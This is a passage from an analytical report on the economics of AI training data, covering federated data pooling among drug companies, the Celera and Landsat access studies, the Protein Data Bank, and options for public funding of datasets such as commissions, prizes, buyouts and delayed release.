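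### A billion times more data?

Trask and Strahm promise access to a million times more data in their title, and a billion times more in part of their argument. The larger figure compares the world's 180 zettabytes of data with the training sets of models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. The ratio is still a billion for the largest set they list, the 180 terabytes of text that trained Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from data. At 3 gigabytes an hour, a single security camera would record 180 terabytes of high-definition video in about seven years, and a model would learn far less about the world from that footage of a car park than from Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens of text.

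The 180 zettabytes also closely match a widely quoted forecast by the research firm IDC of all the data that people and machines would create, capture, copy and consume in 2025. That total counts a film again each time somebody streams it. IDC has estimated that only about 2% of the data from one year survives into the next. The table starts from that estimate and applies three further discounts, which are illustrative guesses. An exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte.

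| Data remaining | Share kept at this step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the forecast | | 180 zettabytes |
| Still stored a year later | 2% | 3.6 zettabytes |
| Neither video nor machine logs | 10% | 360 exabytes |
| Not a duplicate | 10% | 36 exabytes |
| Lawful to use, with a willing owner | 10% | 3.6 exabytes |

That leaves 20,000 times the Llama training set instead of a billion times. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, and some of the discarded video would be valuable for training robots.

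OpenMined's position paper also gives a narrower, text-only estimate that people write 55 quadrillion tokens each year, or roughly 3,500 times the largest training sets. But the ratio is 2,750 using the paper's own figure of 20 trillion tokens for the largest set, and about 1,500 using Qwen3's 36 trillion. The 55 quadrillion is also doubtful, because the paper's daily figure for emails and instant messages alone is twelve times its daily total for all text. Private messages are also among the hardest texts to use lawfully, and many contain little more than routine exchanges such as dinner plans.

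The power law from the image-recognition experiments implies that 1,500 times as much equally useful data would cut the error rate by about 44%. Developers would also need enough computing power to process it. Trask and Strahm argue that laboratories can't be secretly training on 10 to 100 times more data than they report, because that would take 10 to 100 times the computing power. Nobody could train on a billion times more data soon by that reasoning, even if every owner agreed. Developers would have to choose a small part of it, so the benefit would depend on whether the best private collections contain something that public data lacks.

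### What drug companies gained by pooling

Drug companies have run the most thorough test of sharing the use of data without sharing a copy. In the MELLODDY project, which ran from 2019 to 2022 with European Union support, ten of them trained a shared model to predict how small molecules behave in the body. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that each company kept its molecules on its own server and sent only protected updates to the model's parameters. The partners could not compare their collections directly when dividing them into training and test data, because even a list of which molecules resembled a competitor's would have revealed secrets.

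The consortium reported that its models were about 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and could make confident predictions about roughly 10% more new types of molecule. A 2026 review, *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, notes that even companies contributing a great deal of data benefited. This matters because a company with the largest collection might expect its data to help its rivals more than theirs helps it. Still, DeepTech深科技 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet summarising a report in *Nature*, writes that the industry generally considers MELLODDY's gains modest.

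A later project on protein structure did much better. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shape the two form together. These models learn mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 240,000 structures. Only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris sells federated-learning software and organised the project, so the results below are self-reported.

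Five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) further trained OpenFold3, an open model, on 20,167 private structures. This roughly tripled the amount of drug-related data. They tested the model on 1,056 structures they had held back. The first column of results shows how often a model accurately predicted the contact between protein and drug, and the second shows how often it placed the drug within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position.

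| Model | Accurate contact | Correct position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before the extra training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the best public model tested | 40.9% | 36.5% |
| Model trained on all five companies' data | 52.1% | 46.8% |

On a popular public benchmark, AlphaFold 3 predicts more than 75% of positions correctly. The much lower scores here suggest that public benchmarks contain too many structures similar to those in the models' training data. DeepTech also reports that when University of Basel researchers altered the physics of a structure, the models' predictions barely changed, a sign that the models were partly relying on memorization.

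To check whether newer public data could explain the improvement, the companies trained another model only on public structures up to November 2025. It did clearly worse than the pooled model, which also beat every model that a company had trained on its own data. But the lead of 10 or 11 percentage points is over public models, so it includes whatever each company could have gained by itself. A company deciding whether to join needs to know how much more it would gain from pooling.

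The test structures also came from the same five companies, which had not yet tried the model on public benchmarks or against the newest systems. Gabriele Corso, who runs the company behind Boltz-2, found the result plausible because his firm had seen clear improvements when it trained on drug companies' private data. The 20,167 structures would fit easily on a laptop, so overall the result is good evidence that a small, relevant collection can matter more than a vast general one.

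Coordinating the companies was harder than providing the computing power. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes using 80 H100 chips for nearly a month, which would cost about $170,000 at $3 per chip-hour, a small sum for five drug companies. Five security departments had to approve the software, and five research departments had to describe their structures in the same way. Nobody could inspect all the data centrally, so the companies had to find errors by running checks at each site and comparing the results. Every company also had to wait for the slowest one, and a delay of 24 seconds in each round adds up to 40 minutes over 100 rounds.

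The companies received the model instead of money for their data, and it belongs to the members who took part. Eli Lilly uses a similar exchange in TuneLab, a service it launched in 2025. Small biotechnology firms can use 18 models that Lilly trained on data it says cost $1 billion to gather, and contribute their own data in return.

Neither arrangement provides attribution-based control. Once AbbVie has the pooled model, Takeda can't stop it from using the model on a particular disease, and AbbVie can't ask for a prediction that leaves out Takeda's structures. The project avoided copying raw data but did without control over predictions, because every member wanted the model for much the same purpose. The summary of a *Nature* article in Apheris' *alphafold is running out of data* describes the planned model as a tool that "won't be open to academics".

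### Leaks, copycats and rivals

Drug companies worried that an outsider could extract their secrets from the finished model. The project's researchers tried to reconstruct the training data and to work out whether particular molecules had been in it, and found no leak an attacker could use. To confirm that a molecule was in the training data, an attacker would already have needed its complete three-dimensional structure. These results cover only the attacks the researchers tried. Someone may invent better ones, and the members can't recall a model they have already handed out.

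Selling predictions creates a different kind of leak. Suppose a competitor sends a million pictures of moles to the hospital's expert and saves the answers. It can then use the labelled images to train its own model to imitate the expert. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the competitor only uses answers it has paid for. Differential privacy doesn't prevent it either, because the competitor wants the expert's general skill, not information about individual patients. The hospital can limit the number of requests or ban imitation by contract, but a breach is hard to prove. The resale problem remains, though it is smaller than with raw data because the competitor has to pay for each answer.

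Privacy technology also does little about the fear of helping a rival. If Tesla's driving records make Waymo's cars safer, Tesla may lose customers whether or not Waymo sees the records. Attribution-based control would let Tesla allow its data to be used in predictions for city planners but not for Waymo. Tesla might then make available some data it now keeps to itself, but it would also have a more precise way to withhold data from the company that could use it best.

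The drug companies got round this by giving all five members the same model, so none gains much of an advantage over the others, though they all gain one over companies outside. Three of the five have since joined AstraZeneca in a second project, AISB Bind, which will predict how tightly molecules attach to proteins. It uses screening results and measurements of drug potency as well as structures. That three companies returned with more kinds of data is better evidence of the first model's value than Apheris' own praise for it.

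Companies sometimes share copies of their data when it gives them little competitive advantage. In a European project called eTRANSAFE, drug companies pooled more than 10,000 safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. Every company benefits from knowing which kinds of molecule are poisonous, and few would win customers by keeping that knowledge secret. For data like this, a contract may be enough protection, and complicated encryption would only add expense.

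### A programme modelled on ARPANET

Trask and Strahm want the US government to pay for assembling the parts of attribution-based control, as it once paid for ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet. DARPA, the defence research agency, would fund a small team to build and test a working system. The National Science Foundation would subsidise early adopters if they used it throughout their institutions, and the standards agency NIST would write common technical rules. Trask and Strahm argue that the big AI companies won't build such a network themselves, because each profits from data the others lack.

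The drug companies built their network without a government programme, but the first project had only five of them, and each could expect a large gain. Thousands of hospitals that would each gain little are much less likely to organise themselves, so the argument for public help is stronger there. A prototype could test OpenMined's three assumptions and measure the overhead on a modern model instead of one trained on handwritten digits. It should also recruit hospitals that now refuse to share their scans and record how many agree to join, since the design would do little for them if their real objection was the cost of preparing the data or the fear of helping a competitor.

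## When should the public pay for data instead of its users?

Selling predictions instead of copies would give a hospital more control over its images, but it would still exclude researchers who couldn't afford the predictions. A government can include everyone by paying for data and giving it away. Taxpayers then cover the cost, even for datasets that turn out to be useless.

### One dataset, ten research groups

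Suppose a dataset costs $2 million to build and ten research groups could use it. One group values it at $50,000, the next at $100,000, and so on up to $500,000. Together they value it at $2.75 million, so it is worth building.

A seller who charges every group the same price can't recover the cost. It would collect $500,000 by charging either $500,000, which only one group would pay, or $50,000, which all ten would pay. The most it can collect is $1.5 million, for example by charging $250,000 to the six groups willing to pay that much. That price shuts out four groups that would have gained a combined $500,000 from the data. A seller who foresees the loss never builds the dataset.

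Charging different prices can solve the problem. If the seller charges $350,000 to the four groups willing to pay the most and $150,000 to everyone else, eight groups buy and the seller earns exactly $2 million. Three prices, of $400,000, $250,000 and $100,000, would raise $2.25 million from nine groups. But the seller has to find out what each group can afford, and rich groups have a strong incentive to understate it. The seller also has to stop the groups that paid less from passing copies to the others.

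A government only needs to know roughly what the dataset is worth in total, not what each group would pay. But taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. The table assumes it costs $1.30.

| Who pays for the dataset | Groups that use it | Value to them | Cost to society | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, at a single price | 0 (never built) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
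| Users, at two prices | 8 | $2.6 million | $2 million | $600,000 |
| Taxpayers | 10 | $2.75 million | $2.6 million | $150,000 |

Charging two prices is best here, if the seller can make it work. Public funding is better than charging a single price, but it leaves little room for mistakes. If a government pays for twenty datasets like this one and two turn out to be useless, the twenty cost society $52 million, but the other eighteen are worth only $49.5 million.

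The comparison changes when data has many users. With a hundred groups, ten at each value, a single price of $250,000 raises $15 million, which easily pays for the dataset. But that price excludes forty groups that together would have gained $5 million. Public funding would include them for an extra tax burden of $600,000. Even if nine out of ten datasets a funder paid for were worthless, the benefits would slightly exceed the costs.

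The amount a group will pay for data is also a poor measure of its work's value. A university laboratory might offer $50,000 because that is all its grant allows, even if its research could help thousands of patients.

### Genes that were briefly for sale

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to sequence all human genes, began in 1990 and later required its laboratories to post their data online within 24 hours. The company Celera started sequencing in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. By 2003, the public project had sequenced everything in Celera's draft. So for up to two years, the data on some genes came with Celera's contract terms, while the data on the rest was free.

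*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) traced what scientists did with 1,682 Celera genes, about 6% of all known genes. By 2009, they had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories used 3% of the Celera genes in diagnostic tests and 5.4% of the others.

Part of that gap could exist because the public project sequenced genes of known medical importance first. Williams also followed each gene before and after it became free, and compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it sequenced in 2003. Earlier scientific interest did not predict which genes were sequenced later, so the two groups were probably similar. From all the tests, she estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development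 by 20% to 30%. Several years later, scientists still knew less about the genes freed in 2003 than about those freed in 2002, so even a short restriction had a lasting effect.

Celera charged different customers different prices. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, and academics could use the data free for non-commercial research. But anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence, usually after making the discovery, when Celera could demand more. A free research licence may therefore do little for research that people hope to turn into a product.

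Celera may still have done more good than harm. After it announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. Williams measures the harm from Celera's restrictions but doesn't assess whether the world would have been better off without the company.

Other kinds of ownership have done less damage. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had no important effect on later innovation on average. One possible reason is that a patent publishes the gene's sequence, whereas Celera's customers had to agree not to redistribute the data. An AI developer who licenses a dataset usually accepts terms more like Celera's.

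### Cheaper pictures from space

The Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985, the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing the images. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists pass images on for free.

*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examines about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. Clouds and technical faults had left some regions with many clear images and others with few. Easier access should matter more where there are more images, so the paper compares regions that had the best coverage in 1985 with the rest.

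After 1995, publications about well-covered areas roughly tripled relative to the others. The starting average was only 0.15 publications per area per year, so a few heavily studied places could affect the result. The chance that an area had any publication in a given year rose by about 50%, which is perhaps a better measure of how widely research spread.

A typical study needed about six images, so the price cut only lowered its cost from $26,400 to $15,000. Permission to share the images may have mattered more, since five laboratories could now split one purchase and pay $3,000 each. Nagaraj and colleagues can't separate the two effects because both changes happened at the same time.

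Most of the growth came from researchers outside the top 50 universities and outside rich countries. Newcomers' publications were also 15% more likely to cover a place that nobody had studied with Landsat before. Chinese researchers, for example, used the images to study a disease spread by freshwater snails in Sichuan. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because research in China and many other countries was growing quickly anyway.

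Companies benefited too. *The Private Impact of Public Data* finds that significant gold discoveries nearly doubled after Landsat mapped a region, and that new entrants' share of the market rose from about 10% to 25%. Chinese facial-recognition firms developed more commercial software after working with public surveillance video. A government that gives data away may therefore help both scientists and small companies competing with established ones.

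Landsat images became free in 2008. According to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*, downloads rose substantially, and other space agencies adopted similar policies, including one for Europe's Copernicus satellites.

### The archive behind AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank has collected the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules since 1971 and gives them away without restrictions. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which learned from the archive, predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as some laboratory methods. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and all three of that year's winners acknowledged the archive's role.

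Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, calculate that the archive's US centre spends about $420 to check and add each structure, and about $10 a year to keep it. They put the cost of replacing all 214,070 structures held in 2023 at $21 billion, or nearly $100,000 each. Adding a structure therefore costs less than half a percent as much as producing one. Governments and charities had already funded much of the laboratory work, so making the results useful to everyone required little extra spending.

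In the 1980s, a group of scientists campaigned to make depositing data a condition of publication, and most journals eventually adopted the rule. Researchers received no fee for each structure, and they had to share the data behind a discovery if they wanted credit for it. The rule works for academics because their careers depend on publishing, but it gives a drug company no reason to share.

The archive's users save research time worth about $2.5 billion a year, according to an estimate cited in *The economic impact of open science*. The estimate is based on website traffic and surveys of similar services' users, so it could be far too high. But the US government spent about $10 million on the archive's core operations in 2024, so the archive would be worth that money even if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

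In 1971, nobody could have set the right price for AlphaFold's use of the Protein Data Bank, because nobody foresaw it. Structural biologists probably make up less than 1% of the archive's users today. A seller who licensed structures for one purpose at a time would have had to negotiate again for each new use.

### Who goes without

Academic groups often need many datasets but have no product to sell. Microsoft pays HarperCollins $5,000 a title, and at that price a university would owe $50 million to train on 10,000 books. A start-up has to pay before it knows whether its product will work. A non-profit that gives its model away earns nothing from wider use, so a flat licence fee hurts it more than a fee based on revenue. Groups can train on openly licensed text instead, as Comma's developers did, but that text lacks some kinds of writing.

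Copyright law in some countries exempts researchers from paying. In the European Union, universities, other non-profit research bodies, libraries and museums may copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them for scientific research. Copyright owners can't opt out of this exception or override it by contract, though they can opt out of commercial mining. Britain allows anyone with lawful access to do the same for non-commercial research. Japan's exception also covers companies, unless the use would unreasonably harm the owner. American researchers mostly have to rely on fair use.

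An exemption costs sellers nothing when it covers only people who would never have paid. In the example with ten groups, free access for the four groups that can't afford $250,000 would create $500,000 of value without losing the seller a sale. If the exemption also covered a university group that would have paid, the seller would lose $250,000. A broad exemption could therefore reduce the supply of datasets made mainly for universities, such as specialist reference works.

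These exceptions also have limits. They let a researcher copy a journal she can already read, but they don't give her a subscription or require a hospital to send her its scans, and they generally don't let her publish her copies for other scientists. Companies can also benefit indirectly. In 2024, a Hamburg court applied Germany's research exception to LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded a photographer's picture while compiling a free list of links to billions of images, even though companies could use the list too.

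Owners can offer similar terms voluntarily. Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* proposes standard contracts, including one that makes data free for academic use with credit. It also suggests collections that only certain groups may use, such as non-profits or publicly funded AI projects, because open data can help the companies with the most computing power more than anyone else. An owner who offers a free research licence still has to decide what terms apply if a professor who used the data starts a company. Celera's experience suggests settling that before the research begins.

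### What governments built in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up science by combining AI with the federal government's computers and scientific data. Its first-year cohort has 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The newest large awards total $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

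The mission's director, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If money did move from other science, the research it would have funded should be weighed against the mission's benefits. The number of projects is a poor measure of how much new data outsiders can use.

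Britain has promised more than £100 million for a National Data Library, according to the government's progress update, *National Data Library* (2026). The digital minister, Ian Murray, called it "essentially the top skin for what we've already got" in an interview with O'Malley for *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, built a trial version from more than 100,000 public datasets. The trial raised serious concerns about the data's quality and accessibility, according to Horton's *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* (2026).

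According to *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026), by October the government had published over 70 pages that guide people to widely used datasets and had removed more than 60,000 broken links. These changes help people find data that already exists. But the library doesn't currently plan to host data or require public bodies to publish any, so it will do little about data that those bodies prefer to keep to themselves.

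A separate British service is meant to give researchers a single, secure way to use health records. Computer Weekly reports that it was due to begin delivery by the end of 2026 and be fully running by December 2030.

OpenBind, also in Britain, produces new data on how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Drug companies mostly keep such data secret. The government has invested £8 million, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2026). Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026) announced 800 measurements in seven months and a free model. The University of Leeds' *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026) gives a more detailed count of 925 binding events from 699 compounds.

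Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium* gives OpenBind's target as more than 500,000 structures in five years. At the pace of the first release, that would take over 300 years. The pilot was bound to be slow because it included setting up the equipment, but OpenBind would need to work about sixty times faster to meet its target.

The European Union has mostly produced rules and plans so far. Its law creating a European Health Data Space came into force in March 2025 and will require hospitals and other holders to make health records available to approved researchers and companies inside secure computing systems. Most of those rules apply only from March 2029. In November 2025, the European Commission announced "data labs" to help companies and researchers find and pool data for AI. For now, the free images from Copernicus are a much better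 example of how useful European public data can be.

### What a public funder may not know

Supporters of markets argue that officials don't know which data is worth paying for. A company that spends $2 million of its own money on a dataset has a strong reason to check that somebody wants it, while an official who spends public money loses little if nobody does. *The National Data Library roadmap* lists finding out which data is in demand among its long-term aims, not its current work.

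Customers' payments provide useful information about demand, but only from people who can pay. When Landsat's operator charged $4,400 an image, its sales figures left out researchers in poorer countries who had good uses for the images but couldn't afford them. A public funder can also gauge demand by asking research groups what data they lack, or by releasing a small sample and counting who uses it. It should also be able to stop funding a dataset that attracts no users, which is often politically harder than starting to fund one.

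Openness can also drive away people who hold sensitive or commercial data. Berman and Burley estimate that drug companies keep at least 100,000 structures of proteins with attached molecules as trade secrets. They argue that many of these structures no longer have competitive value and that companies should donate them. The companies may disagree about which structures are safe to release. The five companies that trained a shared model on private structures did so only for their own use.

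Timmerman Report's *Harell Data Debuts With $15M To Change Incentives* (2026) describes a commercial alternative. Harell will rent computing power to AI developers, let them train on private biological data, and give the data's owners a share of the revenue. Its founder, Harlan Robins, thinks AI companies have profited from public data without rewarding the people who produced it. The scientists who contributed to the Protein Data Bank had salaries and grants, but investors who paid for a private collection expect a return, so Harell may make available data that a public archive can't. Harell is starting with two datasets and has yet to show that customers want them.

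Free data can also put sellers out of business. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that open collections compete with commercial ones, which limits what sellers can charge. Data Leverage Newsletter describes a hypothetical case in which writers form a collective to negotiate with an AI developer, but a well-meaning research group then releases free textbooks on the same subjects. The price of the writers' work could fall to zero. Society gains if the textbooks are just as good, but loses if the writers would have used the income to cover new subjects. Governments should therefore be wary of paying for data that a competitive market already supplies cheaply.

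For medical records, a government can pay for access without releasing copies. Researchers analyse the records on a secure computer and take away only approved results, as the European and British health services intend. Public money removes the price barrier, and patients keep some protection. Staff must still check applications and results, so access is never as easy as downloading a protein structure.

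### Commissions, prizes and buyouts

The simplest way for a government to combine public money with private producers is to commission a dataset, as AI laboratories do with Mercor's experts, and publish it. Companies and universities bid for the contract, and the winner doesn't need to keep the data secret to earn its fee. The government still has to specify what it wants, but it can lower the risk of paying for unhelpful data by paying in stages and testing whether early batches improve a model. OpenBind plans to test AI models on measurements they haven't seen, which could show whether its data is helping.

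With a prize, the government pays only for a finished dataset that meets its standard and doesn't have to pick a producer in advance. But several teams may do the same work. If three teams with equal chances each spend $2 million competing for one prize, the prize has to be at least $6 million for them to expect to break even. Small laboratories may also struggle to pay for the work up front. A contract is cheaper when the method is well known, so prizes are better suited to data that nobody is sure how to collect.

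The government can also buy an existing dataset and make it free. In 1998, the economist Michael Kremer proposed using auctions to set the price for buying out patents. Companies would submit sealed bids for a patent. The government would usually pay the owner a price based on the bids, plus a markup, and put the invention in the public domain. In a few randomly chosen cases, it would let the top bidder buy the patent, to give companies a reason to bid honestly. Williams suggests that a government could have bought out Celera's rights with a scheme like this.

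In the example with ten groups, a bidder who had to charge a single price would offer at most $1.5 million for the right to sell the dataset. A markup of one-third would bring the payment to $2 million, enough to cover the cost of building the dataset. If the dataset already existed, the government could buy it for $1.5 million and give access to the four groups that the single price shuts out. They would gain $500,000, but the taxes to fund the purchase would impose a burden of $450,000, so it would barely be worthwhile. A government should gain more by buying data that many potential users can't afford. Bidders would also need a way to test a dataset without taking a copy.

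Delayed release needs less tax money than full public funding. Suppose the government gives a company $500,000 towards the $2 million dataset, and the company sells it to six groups for $250,000 each before making it free two years later. The company covers its costs, and the tax burden is $150,000 instead of $600,000. Delayed release is better than full public funding as long as the dataset, once free, is still worth more than a tenth of its original value to the four excluded groups.

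Delayed release fails if too many customers wait for the free version. Some drug companies paid Celera even though they knew the public project would release the same genes within two years, because they wanted a head start. Universities with tight budgets might well wait, and Williams' results suggest that even a one-year delay can hold research back for much longer. Delayed release therefore works better for data with a few impatient commercial buyers than for data that mainly academics need.
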